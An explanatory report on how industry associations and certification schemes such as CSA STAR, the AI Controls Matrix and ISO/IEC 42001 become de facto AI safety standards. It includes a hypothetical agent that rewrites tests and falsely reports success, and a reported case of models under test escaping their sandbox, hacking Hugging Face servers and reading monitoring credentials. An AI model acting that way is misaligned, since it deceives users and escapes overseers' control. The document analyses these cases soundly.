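# Industry associations and professional certification bodies as makers of de facto AI safety standards

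## What are these bodies, and when does a voluntary standard bind?

Industry associations and professional certification bodies are private organisations that set expectations for how a trade does its work. For artificial intelligence, they publish lists of safeguards, questionnaires that buyers send to suppliers, and exams for the people who run the systems. Very few of these expectations are law, but a company that sells AI to banks or hospitals may be unable to close a sale without meeting them.

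Governments have left these bodies considerable freedom to set standards. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, points out that the European Union has postponed some of the most demanding parts of its AI Act until 2027 and 2028, while the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analyses more than 500 AI standards and argues that legislators are handing the detailed decisions to technical bodies that are relatively opaque and sometimes captured. In *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security firm, says that many new AI security initiatives are attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate.

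Many of the people who write these standards are computer-security specialists who know a great deal about keeping intruders out of systems. It is less clear that their standards catch an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers or users, which is a different danger even when the damage looks the same.

### Who does what, and who pays

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) writes controls, which are stated safeguards that an organisation must have in place and that a buyer or auditor can ask it to prove. CSA grew out of a conference talk in 2008, and its *History* names three founding charter companies, PGP, Qualys and Zscaler, all security vendors. Volunteers in working groups draft its documents, including the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards for AI systems. CSA also runs STAR, a public registry of suppliers' security assessments. The Cloud Security Alliance profile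 lists cloud providers, AI companies and their corporate customers among its members.

CSA's income comes mostly from what it sells. It is a business league for tax purposes, and the filings on ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance* page show revenue of $9.37 million in 2023, about 90% of it from programme services and none from donations. Its *Form 990* for 2019 reports revenue of $5.42 million, including about $2.19 million from memberships and $1.24 million from an individual certificate in cloud security. Under the *CSA Corporate Membership Agreement* (2026), what a $9,000 fee buys includes working-group participation and "a seat where the standards get set".

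So the companies that will have to meet the controls help pay for and write them. Customers are also members and have every reason to want demanding controls, so this does not by itself make the controls weak. But someone with nothing to sell or buy has little reason to pay for membership. CSA's new charity, the CSAI Foundation, can take grants and donations for AI safety work, which may broaden participation somewhat.

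AI developers pay more directly for the Coalition for Secure AI, which writes security guidance and frameworks. MeriTalk's *Tech Biggies Launch Secure by Design AI Coalition* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were among its founding sponsors. Its top tier of sponsors includes Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the accounting firm EY and, since February 2026, Meta. OASIS Open, a nonprofit consortium, hosts the coalition. OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) says that many OASIS standards are later ratified by formal standards bodies and appear in government procurement, so a sponsor's influence can extend beyond the coalition. OWASP, a volunteer-based nonprofit funded by donations, memberships and events, publishes widely used lists of software flaws, including one for applications built on language models.

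New groups keep appearing. NVIDIA assembled nearly 40 companies for the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, without Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, and membership had passed 120 about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

ISC2, ISACA and the IAPP certify people. ISC2 is the nonprofit behind the CISSP, a long-established security qualification. ISACA began among auditors of computer systems, and the IAPP serves privacy professionals. Their members are individuals, and much of their income comes from dues, training and exam fees. ISACA and the IAPP already offer AI credentials, and *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) includes them in its comparison of the field. ISC2 expects to offer its own AI security exam in early 2027, partly because its members asked it to take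 a more vocal role in AI safety and security.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are more formal. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to draft the standards. Members' dues and sales of the standards help pay for the work. In 1987 the two organisations set up a joint committee for information technology, which by 2019 had published some 3,000 standards on subjects ranging from the JPEG image format to data security (Cihon, *Standards for AI Governance*, 2019). In December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on how a company manages AI.

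Private firms, not ISO, audit companies against ISO standards. These firms include Schellman, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the large accounting firms. The company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. BSI is also Britain's national standards body, so it both helps write ISO standards and sells audits against them.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association of AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its member firms fund it. It publishes shared practices for testing and managing the most capable models but issues no certificates.

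### From guidance to accreditation

Suppose an association publishes guidance recommending that employers promptly remove a departing employee's computer access. Nobody can check "promptly", so the standard's writers turn the recommendation into a control, which requires the employer to disable the account within 24 hours of the last working day. The employer then needs evidence, such as the personnel department's list of leavers and a log of closed accounts. In an audit, an outsider picks 25 leavers from the past year and compares their last working days with the dates their accounts were closed. If the employer meets this control and the others, the auditor's firm issues a certificate. In accreditation, a national body examines that firm and formally recognises it as competent and impartial.

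Each step makes the claim narrower and easier to check. An auditor who finds that all 25 accounts were closed on time still doesn't know whether one of those people copied the customer database before leaving.

Many companies stop short of certification. In a self-assessment, the company answers the questions itself and no outside auditor checks the answers. In an attestation, an accountant examines the company's controls and writes a report with an opinion on them. SOC 2 reports, common among American software suppliers, are one example. An attestation report can contain more information than a certificate because the accountant describes the tests and any failures, but the customer has to read it.

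Accreditors also need a way to trust one another across borders. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced two older bodies, has managed the arrangements for this. *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, an announcement by the British accreditor UKAS, gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Accreditation can take a while to reach a new field. UKAS accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026, the first such accreditation under its scheme and about two years after the standard came out.

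According to ILAC, international recognition covers certificates for management systems, products, processes and persons, which buyers can easily confuse. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an auditor that it assigns duties, assesses risks, documents decisions and responds to problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold one. As the CEPA article notes, the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that Claude cannot be misused. A product certificate would rest on tests of the product itself, as it does for an electrical appliance. A personal credential means that someone passed an exam, and that person may later change employers.

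There are practical reasons why AI has more certificates for organisations than for products. Schiff contrasts standards for processes, which auditors can verify fairly easily but companies can satisfy by ticking boxes, with standards for outcomes, which let companies choose their own methods but are hard to audit and open to gaming. Even the ISO/IEC documents on testing AI for robustness and bias often don't set exact numerical thresholds, so an auditor would have little basis for passing or failing a model.

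### What does a company lose by refusing?

A de facto standard is a voluntary standard that market or institutional pressure makes hard to refuse, even though no law requires it. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, uses the term more loosely for common company practices, such as the account verification marks that Twitter introduced and Facebook and Instagram adopted. But a common practice does not bind companies if they can follow only the parts that suit them. For example, Gupta found that developers pick and choose what to disclose in model cards, the documents that describe how they trained and tested a model.

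A better test is what a company loses by refusing to follow the standard. The standard binds if the company would lose a contract, its insurance cover or a whole class of customers, and no other evidence would satisfy the customer or insurer. It is voluntary in the ordinary sense if the company would lose nothing, or only a little goodwill. This can vary by buyer, so the same document may bind a firm that sells to hospitals but not a games studio.

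Cihon lists several pressures on companies to follow voluntary standards: government purchasing rules, multinationals' demands on their contractors, lower insurance premiums and some protection in lawsuits. Compatibility standards need none of these, because wireless equipment that ignores the Wi-Fi protocol won't connect to other Wi-Fi devices. With safety standards, as with pollution controls, the company bears the cost and other people get much of the benefit, so someone outside the company has to check whether it complies and reward or punish it.

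That can work up to a point. Companies held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO's environmental management standard in 2017, even though the whole process could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Cihon adds that the standard has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

Cihon's analysis implies that market pressure on an activity weakens the further it is from an ordinary sale, so a safety standard for basic AI research is unlikely to develop without a deliberate effort by the AI community. A buyer can ask a supplier about passwords and expect an answer, but has much less influence over what a laboratory does with a model months before it goes on sale.

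The US Department of Defense can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. Its project managers can choose whether to use ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a standard for how engineers plan, build and maintain a system. A manager who chooses it cites it in the request for proposals, includes it in the contract and judges the contractor's work against it. No law requires a software firm to follow 15288, but a firm that refuses loses the contract. The standard binds only under that contract, and only as far as the manager wants, because the department tells managers to remove requirements that do not fit the project.

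ISO/IEC 42001 is a borderline case. Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have certificates, and the CEPA article calls the standard AI's first global "trust mark", of value to nervous corporate customers. A supplier without a certificate probably has to explain more to those customers. But the article names no company that lost a sale for lacking one, and the executive it quotes, from the video company Synthesia, praises the structure that standards gave the firm, which is a reason to adopt one voluntarily. Companies that refuse certification also lose no legal advantage in Europe. A separate European standard, published in July 2026, will give companies that follow it a presumption that they comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act, once the European Commission recognises it. On this evidence, ISO/IEC 42001 is popular and useful. It would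 pass the test wherever buyers required it for bidding and accepted no substitute.

### Security risk and alignment-relevant risk

Security risk is the risk that an attacker, an insider or a technical weakness compromises a system or its data. For example, a thief might get in through a former employee's login.

Alignment-relevant risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, including by deceiving them or resisting correction. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) to fix a program until it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests and reports that the program now works. Nobody broke in, and the agent had permission to edit every file it changed, but it did something the user did not want and misled the user about it.

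Certificate names don't reliably show which of these two risks a certificate covers, because "safety" in this trade can mean either or both. CSA offers a credential called Trusted AI Safety Expert. Poireault (2026) reports in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* that ISC2's chief executive spoke of "the AI safety and security space" when announcing an exam on securing AI-enabled environments.

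Some events are both. In July 2026 two OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. No outside attacker was directing them. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

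Hugging Face had good reason to treat this as an intrusion. Familiar controls such as patching software promptly and handling credentials more carefully make such an intrusion harder for a person or a model, and an effective sandbox will contain a misbehaving model whatever its reasons. But an auditor could confirm that all these controls are in place without asking why a model under test looked for a way out, or whether the next model will too.

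## How did a cloud security questionnaire become a condition of sale?

Cloud computing made security harder for customers to check. A company that kept its records on its own servers could inspect the locks and test the backups. When it rented another firm's servers, it usually had to take that firm's word on security, as did the firm's other customers.

The Cloud Security Alliance developed in response to this problem in the years after the 2008 conference talk. Its volunteers wrote the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), a catalogue of safeguards for cloud services, and matched its controls to requirements in rules that many suppliers already had to follow. *CSA STAR* (2020), a factsheet from the certification firm LRQA, lists several of these rules, including the payment-card industry's rules, US health-privacy law and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for how an organisation manages information security.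 A supplier that has already collected evidence about its encryption for one of them can reuse it, so adopting the matrix takes less work than adopting a new standard would.

### From a catalogue to a public registry

CSA wrote the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) to help buyers find out which suppliers have the catalogue's safeguards in place. It breaks each control into questions for the supplier. Docfly's *Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) v3.1* (2022) is a completed example from an Italian digital-archiving service. One control on software development leads to at least five questions, including whether the supplier scans its code automatically for security defects before release, whether it also reviews the code by hand, and whether it checks that its own software vendors follow industry standards.

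The supplier answers each question with yes, no or not applicable. A company that scans its code every night and one that scanned it once before a big release can both answer yes. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for CECloud Industry Cloud Platform* (2024) explains that there is also space to justify each answer. A careful supplier will use it to say how often it scans its code.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Program for AI*, the alliance opened its STAR registry in 2011, and the registry listed more than 3,400 assessments by 2025. The same document announced an extension to AI services. The registry let a supplier answer a security questionnaire once, in public, and send every later customer to the same page.

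### Why the most common questionnaire wins

Suppose 200 buyers each want to question the same 50 suppliers. If every buyer writes its own questionnaire, the suppliers have to complete 200 × 50 = 10,000. If all the buyers accept one shared questionnaire, each supplier completes it once, for a total of 50. At eight hours per questionnaire, the suppliers' work falls from 80,000 hours to 400.

That is the best case. If only half the buyers accept the shared version, each supplier still completes 100 private questionnaires as well as the shared one, for a total of 5,050 across all suppliers. In a June 2025 announcement, carried by Security Today as *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing*, CSA claims only that publishing to the registry "helps alleviate the need to fill out multiple customer questionnaires".

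Buyers save less work than suppliers do. They no longer have to write questions and chase replies, but each of the 200 buyers still has to read 50 sets of answers, so the total remains 10,000 readings.

The number of questionnaires a supplier avoids by answering a shared one depends on how many buyers accept it, not on the quality of its questions. Suppose 120 of a supplier's 200 buyers accept questionnaire A, 30 accept questionnaire B, and the other 50 insist on their own. Answering A replaces 120 questionnaires with one, which saves the supplier 119, while answering B saves it 29. A supplier with time for only one of the two will answer A.

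Suppose another buyer then has to choose between A and B. If 45 of the 50 suppliers have published answers to A and 10 have published answers to B, the buyer would have to chase five suppliers for answers to A or 40 for answers to B. Even a buyer who thinks B has better questions may well choose A, which gives the next supplier one more reason to answer A. An early lead can therefore last long after someone has written a better questionnaire.

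Publishing answers to the questionnaire can turn from a convenience into a condition of sale without anyone deciding to make it compulsory. When few suppliers have published answers, buyers don't mind if a supplier hasn't. Once 45 out of 50 have, assessing the other five takes extra work, and the easiest thing for a buyer to do is leave them off the shortlist.

The evidence that private buyers behave this way is thin. TrustAtlas' *CSA STAR*, an anonymous reference page, reports that many large companies ask suppliers for the CAIQ and that a published registry entry satisfies the request, but it names no buyers and gives no figures. A bank with enough bargaining power can insist on its own questions. It may have good reason to, because a shared questionnaire can't cover what that bank plans to do with the service.

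### What an audit adds

The self-assessment is STAR's Level 1. Level 2 requires an outside auditor, and CSA attached it to audits that many suppliers were buying anyway. Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Your Cloud Services Need the CSA STAR Registry Listing* describes Level 2 assessments based on ISO/IEC 27001 and on SOC 2.

A supplier with an ISO/IEC 27001 audit can add STAR Certification, which dates from 2013. The certification firm checks the supplier against both the ISO standard and the Cloud Controls Matrix. According to LRQA, it also rates how mature the supplier's controls are. A supplier that buys SOC 2 reports can instead add STAR Attestation, where the accountant examines the matrix's controls alongside the usual SOC 2 criteria.

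An ISO auditor already looks at, for example, how the supplier grants and removes its employees' access to data. For STAR, the auditor also has to consider problems particular to the cloud, such as whether one customer could reach another customer's files on a shared machine. Much of the evidence is the same and the auditor is already there, so the supplier pays for some extra work rather than a second full audit.

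The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also charges suppliers for Level 2 certification and attestation, and the fees fund its STAR programme. The certification fee ranges from €600 for a supplier with up to ten employees in scope to €12,000 for one with more than 1,500. Attestation costs between $650 and $13,300. A supplier with 100 employees in scope would pay CSA €3,600 for certification or $4,050 for attestation, on top of the auditor's bill. Corporate members get 20% off. Level 1 is free to publish, according to TrustAtlas, so CSA has a financial interest in buyers asking for Level 2.

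Buyers have their own reason to ask for a Level 2 listing, because if they trust the auditor, they can check a certificate's scope and date in a few minutes instead of reading some 250 answers in the shared questionnaire. The date matters because a Level 2 attestation lasts one year and a certificate three, according to *CSA STAR*, a guide from the compliance-software company Hyperproof. TrustAtlas describes Level 3, which is based on continuous auditing, as rarely used.

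### What public buyers demand

Governments publish their purchasing rules, which makes their demands easier to trace than those of private companies. In Italy, the government's digital agency, AgID, used its *Criteri per la qualificazione di servizi SaaS per il Cloud della PA* (2018) to set the terms for software that suppliers run online for their customers. Starting six months after the rule took effect, public bodies could buy such software only if AgID had qualified it.

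Italy accepted the questionnaire but did not require it. A supplier could qualify by declaring that it held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate extended with ISO/IEC 27017 for cloud security and ISO/IEC 27018 for personal data in the cloud. Alternatively, it could carry out the CSA STAR Self-Assessment ("In alternativa, il Fornitore SaaS effettua il CSA STAR Self-Assessment"), which meant completing the CAIQ and publishing it on its own website.

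A small software firm with no ISO certificate could enter the public-sector market by answering the CAIQ, a free questionnaire. Without one or the other it could not enter at all, so the CAIQ was close to compulsory for such a firm, though a larger competitor with the ISO certificates could ignore it. AgID's *Qualificazione servizi cloud*, a guide for applicants, shows that suppliers of rented servers and development platforms needed the ISO certificates and could not answer the questionnaire instead.

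AgID did not have to check the answers before a sale, so a public body might buy the software before anyone outside the supplier had verified them. A service became qualified as soon as the agency's website had correctly received the application, and it stayed qualified for 24 months. The application counted as a formal declaration under Italian law, and AgID could investigate at any time and withdraw the qualification.

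Italy has since become stricter. The national cybersecurity agency, ACN, took over the scheme, and its *Regolamento per le Infrastrutture Digitali e per i Servizi Cloud* (2024) sets the current terms for private suppliers. At the lowest of its four levels, which covers ordinary government data, a supplier needs certification to the same three ISO standards or Cloud Security Alliance STAR Level 2 certification, so a self-assessment is no longer enough. For applications made more than six months after the regulation took effect, the certificate must also come from an accredited certifier.

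A supplier that chooses STAR Certification still has to pass the ISO/IEC 27001 audit that STAR builds on, so in practice the matrix replaces only the two cloud extensions. According to ACN's presentation of the regulation, a supplier that falls short of the qualification requirements normally has 45 days to fix the problem. If it fails, ACN revokes the qualification, and the supplier's public customers normally have up to six months to stop using the service.

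Texas also restricts what its agencies may buy, but gives STAR a weaker role. The state's Department of Information Resources (DIR) runs a certification scheme, set out in its *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program (TX-RAMP) Program Manual* (2023). Agencies may sign or renew contracts only for cloud services that comply with the scheme. Suppliers normally complete the state's own questionnaire and a workbook explaining how they meet each control.

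An outside audit can shorten this process. Texas DIR's *TX-RAMP Fast Track Assessment* lists CSA STAR among the "third-party assessments or audit reports" suppliers may submit, along with SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and several others. It does not specify a STAR level, but a self-assessment would hardly count as a third-party audit. Under the 2023 manual, DIR could certify a service for low-impact systems based wholly or partly on such an audit. For more sensitive systems, the audit could reduce the paperwork but did not guarantee certification. DIR could refuse any audit at its discretion.

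The Texas Administrative Code favours government-oriented schemes. DIR "shall accept" a supplier's authorisation under FedRAMP, the US federal programme for approving cloud services, or StateRAMP, its counterpart for state governments, but it "may allow" other outside audits. A supplier with FedRAMP approval therefore has something close to a right to certification, while one with a STAR certificate depends on DIR's discretion. These details may have changed, because a new manual took effect in February 2026, according to Knox Systems' *What Is TX-RAMP*.

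The United Kingdom built its own shared questionnaire for G-Cloud, the framework through which public bodies buy cloud services. Digital Marketplace's *Tell us your views the G-Cloud security approach* (2014) describes a plan in which suppliers would choose their security answers from yes/no options or short menus, and officials would check a random sample. From the sixth round of G-Cloud, the answers would be mandatory and count as a formal declaration. This saves the same work as the CAIQ, but the government issues the questionnaire instead of CSA. *How Digital Marketplace suppliers have been evaluated*, a British government web page, shows that even the framework's basic conditions rested on suppliers' own statements.

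Two procurement documents on Contracts Finder, the British government's site for public contracts, include a question about whether the supplier has "a current CSA Security, Trust & Assurance Registry (STAR) certification" and when it obtained it. A supplier can answer no, but the answer can matter even without a formal penalty. Digital Marketplace wanted standard answers partly so that buyers could filter their search results, and a buyer who filters by certificate won't see suppliers without one.

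None of these governments accepts only STAR. Italy comes closest to requiring it, since a supplier there must have either STAR or a particular set of ISO certificates to sell to public bodies. CSA succeeded in getting STAR onto short lists of acceptable evidence, alongside much older standards. A supplier with none of the other items on such a list then had to consider STAR.

### How much of the registry has an auditor seen?

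CSA's figure of more than 3,400 assessments combines self-assessments and audits, and no reliable breakdown is available. A supplier with several services may be counted more than once. A buyer who hears that a supplier is "on the STAR registry" has to open the entry to find out whether an auditor was involved.

Even officials have blurred the difference between self-assessment and certification. In its guide, AgID told suppliers who chose the self-assessment to give the web address of their "certificato", although no outside body had certified anything. A purchasing officer who reads only the word "certificate" will reasonably assume that someone else checked the supplier's answers.

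In its announcement in Security Today, CSA admits that Level 1 answers "vary widely" in quality and that customers have to interpret them. CSA proposes to address this with Valid-AI-ted, a tool that uses a language model to grade each answer against CSA's guidance. The supplier gets the detailed scores privately and, if it passes, a badge to display on the registry. Members can resubmit as often as they like, and non-members up to ten times.

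This should get rid of vague and careless answers, which would help buyers, but it is still far from an audit. The tool grades only what the supplier has written, so a supplier with a poor grade for its answer on backups could raise the grade by writing a better answer without improving the backups. An auditor can test the backups by asking the supplier to restore a file.

A buyer also needs to check which service the auditor examined. A small software company may rent its servers from a large cloud provider that holds many certificates. Under the Texas DIR manual, the company cannot use the provider's infrastructure audit to qualify its software for the Fast Track. The provider's auditor may have examined the data centre but not the software company's code or who in its office can open customers' files.

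## How do the AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI work?

An AI service often involves more companies than an ordinary cloud service does. A hospital might buy a note-taking program from a software firm that reaches a language model through a second company's platform. A third company trained the model, and everything runs on a fourth company's servers. If the program leaks a patient's records, the hospital will want to know which of these companies should have prevented it.

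The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) divides responsibility among five roles in its AI Controls Matrix (AICM): the AI customer (the hospital in this example), the application provider, the orchestrated service provider (here, the platform), the model provider and the cloud service provider. CSA released the current version in June 2026. It has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, or subject areas, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). CSA publishes it with a questionnaire of 320 questions, advice for each role and instructions for auditors.

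The same control can require different work from different companies. For example, one control requires a process for managing audits. Under Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a model provider should gather evidence such as model documentation, training datasets and logs. An auditor who follows Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* would instead find out how an AI customer assesses its suppliers.

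Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* describes four steps for a company that uses the matrix. The company identifies the AI systems it needs to protect, chooses the controls that apply to its role, puts them in place and checks the result with the questionnaire. Because the company itself decides which systems and controls to include, a buyer should look at what it left out.

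### How much of the matrix is about AI?

The AICM contains all the controls in CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix, plus others. Seventeen of its 18 domains come from the cloud matrix and cover areas such as encryption, personnel and data-centre security. The remaining domain, Model Security, is unique to the AICM.

The first version of the AICM had 243 controls, and the edition of the cloud matrix in use at the time had 197, so CSA added roughly 46, about 19% of the AICM's total. Thirteen of those are in Model Security, and the other 33 are in the older domains. Application security, for example, has a control against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

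Version 1.1 has four more controls, but CSA also matched it to a newer edition of the cloud matrix, so some or all of the four may be cloud controls. Probably 40 to 50 of the current 247 controls are specific to AI.

This count understates the attention to AI, because CSA has also written AI-specific advice for many of the inherited controls. For the control on encrypting data, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* directs auditors to check that the provider encrypts its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. For the control on logging who enters a building, auditors check that the logs cover access to the chips that run the models. These inherited controls matter for AI because someone who copies the weights has effectively stolen the model.

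A supplier that already meets the cloud matrix may have evidence for about four-fifths of the AICM's controls. CSA has also mapped the AICM to the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and other frameworks.

Virtualization Review lists Model Security among the changes in version 1.1, but the domain dates from version 1.0. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which maps the earlier version to a US government catalogue of controls, already includes all 13 of the domain's controls. The mistake is easy to make because Bregkou describes the domain under the heading "What's New" and mentions only in passing that CSA introduced it earlier.

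Most of the 13 controls protect a model from attack or accident. They require companies to:

- secure the systems that train the model
- scan model files for hidden attacks
- document the model (three controls)
- work out how an attacker might fool the model, and harden it against those attacks (two controls)
- detect tampering and sign model files (two controls)
- watch for sudden drops in performance
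- plan for failures
- assess the risks of openly available models
- store models in file formats that cannot smuggle in malicious code

The CSAI Foundation, CSA's charity, is preparing a separate annex on catastrophic risks such as loss of human oversight.

### One control, from its text to the registry

For example, the control on model integrity, MDS-08, requires a company to calculate checksums for its saved copies of a model and compare them at least once a year, depending on the risk, or after the model changes hands. A checksum is a short code computed from the contents of a file. If an intruder changes even one of the billions of numbers in the model, the checksum no longer matches the one on record.

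The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives the text of each control, questions about it, and a section where the supplier justifies its answers and provides evidence. For MDS-08, a supplier would have to say whether it makes these comparisons and could then explain how often.

The questionnaire has 320 questions for 247 controls. If every control has at least one question, at most 73 can have more than one, so at least 174 have exactly one. For most controls, a single "yes" therefore has to cover everything in the control's text.

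CSA gives model providers more specific advice. Whenever a provider changes a model, it should save a new copy with a checksum and version number, and record this in a log that nobody can alter. If the provider uses cryptographic keys, it should replace them on a schedule and limit who can access them.

An auditor then has seven things to examine, including the written process for making checksums, the strength of the algorithm, the records for every released version, whether the provider checks a model after each transfer, and who can edit the stored checksums. Edit access matters because an intruder who can replace both the model and its recorded checksum will leave no mismatch. None of the seven steps includes recomputing the checksum of a model in use, although an auditor could do so and would learn more from it than from the paperwork.

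Finally, the supplier's answer appears on CSA's public STAR registry. A buyer has to check that the supplier answered the AI questionnaire. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Dedicated Inference, Managed APIs, Training* (2026) covers a service that trains and runs AI models, but its self-assessment uses the cloud questionnaire. That questionnaire has no Model Security domain, so a buyer would learn about the supplier's cloud controls but not its model checksums.

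Even a perfect answer on MDS-08 shows only that the model in use is the one the provider meant to release. A model that learned in training to rewrite tests instead of fixing programs would still have a matching checksum.

### Who wrote the controls, and how carefully?

Bregkou credits the controls to CSA's Security Controls Catalog Working Group and its wider research community. She also thanks the people and organisations who commented on the first release and "helped shape this update". She does not name them or say which comments CSA accepted, so readers can't tell whether a model developer asked for a weaker control or whether CSA rejected a customer's request for a stronger one. Since companies pay for membership partly to take part in working groups, a public record of comments and replies would be useful.

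Some of the guidance contains editing errors. Under the control on secure file formats, the auditing guidelines for model providers contain text about the duties of an orchestrated service provider. For the control on openly available models, CSA marks its implementation advice to model providers "Not Applicable" but gives their auditors six things to check, so a provider could follow the advice exactly and have no evidence to show its auditor. These errors are easy to fix, but until CSA fixes them, two auditors could reasonably ask the same company for different evidence.

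### What does each level of STAR for AI add?

CSA launched STAR for AI in October 2025, with the same basic structure as its cloud programme. At Level 1, a supplier completes the AI questionnaire and publishes its answers. It can also submit them to Valid-AI-ted, the language-model grader that CSA introduced for cloud suppliers in June 2025, and receive a badge if they pass. CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists a "STAR for AI Level 1 certification" among the benefits of this option, even though no outside auditor has examined the service.

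Level 2 opened on 20 November 2025. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that day that Microsoft and the customer-service software company Zendesk were the first to reach it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lists the three parts of the original version as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, a completed AI questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score.

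This was weaker than Level 2 of the cloud programme, where an outside auditor checks the supplier against the Cloud Controls Matrix. The certifier examined how the company managed AI, but the company itself answered the questions about individual controls, and a language model graded the answers. None of the three parts required an auditor to check the model checksums, for example. Zendesk's chief trust and security officer, Vinay Patel, said Level 2 gave customers "clear, independently validated assurance" of how the company manages AI. That was a fair description of the ISO certificate, but a customer could easily assume that an auditor had also checked the answers about controls.

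CSA also let suppliers answer yes for a control they had put in place with minor gaps, if they documented the gaps and set a date for fixing them. This is sensible because few companies would otherwise admit to a gap, but it means buyers have to read the explanations and not just count the yeses.

In November 2026 CSA set out more routes to Level 2. Catugal (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*, reported three routes to certification and a separate one to an attestation. The table shows what each level requires.

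| Level or route | Outside audit it builds on | Must the AI questionnaire pass Valid-AI-ted? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | None | No |
| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | None | Yes |
| Level 2, certification | ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | Yes |
| Level 2, certification | ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) | Yes |
| Level 2, certification | ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes |
| Level 2, attestation | SOC 2 | Yes |

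The attestation clearly goes further than the 2025 version, because it offers independent validation that a company's AI controls are well designed and work in practice. The certification routes probably go further too, since CSA now describes the additional controls on the ISO/IEC 42001 route as "implemented and assessed", although it does not specify how the certifier and Valid-AI-ted divide the assessment.

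The choice of routes also makes CSA's Level 2 label harder to interpret. A cloud company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can now reach Level 2 without an audit of its AI management system, while a company on the ISO/IEC 42001 route can reach it without the information-security certificate. A bank worried about stolen data and one worried about badly supervised AI decisions would have reason to prefer providers that took different routes.

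The first registrants answered version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire, the version the registry then accepted, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025). Their answers may not cover the controls that CSA added or reworded in 2026.

### How accurate is the automated grader?

Every route to Level 2 now depends on Valid-AI-ted, so its mistakes could affect audited suppliers as well as self-assessed ones. In its November 2025 announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance said a badge means the supplier's answers met its benchmarks for completeness, clarity and "governance maturity", which are based on the AICM's implementation and auditing guidelines. Like the cloud version, the tool assesses a supplier's written answers, not its actual practices.

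In *Valid-AI-ted*, the Cloud Security Alliance promises that automated reviews will be uniform and give feedback within minutes, compared with weeks for manual spot checks. It also predicts that buyers will soon filter the registry by score. For now, buyers see only the badge, so they can't tell a supplier that barely passed from one with excellent answers.

The evidence on the tool's accuracy is poor. When the Cloud Security Alliance launched the tool in June 2025, it promised "objective, accurate, and rapid validation" but gave no error rate and no comparison with human assessors. It licenses the scoring rubric and prompts to companies that want to build the scoring into their own compliance products. Licensing lets more people inspect the method but could also let a supplier rehearse its answers before submitting them.

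The nearest available test involved a different task. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had a language model sort 20 AICM controls by what they do, such as preventing a loss or supporting a decision. She then compared its choices with those of a human expert. She measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts matches that would occur by chance:

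κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The discount matters when most of the items belong in one category. If the expert puts 12 of the 20 controls in one category and a model puts all 20 there, they agree on 60% of the controls. But chance would also produce 60% agreement, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.

Voicu's model scored 0.847 for agreement with the expert, which is high. A second figure, 0.924, comes from treating three runs of the model and the expert as four raters. It is less informative because runs of the same model tend to agree with each other.

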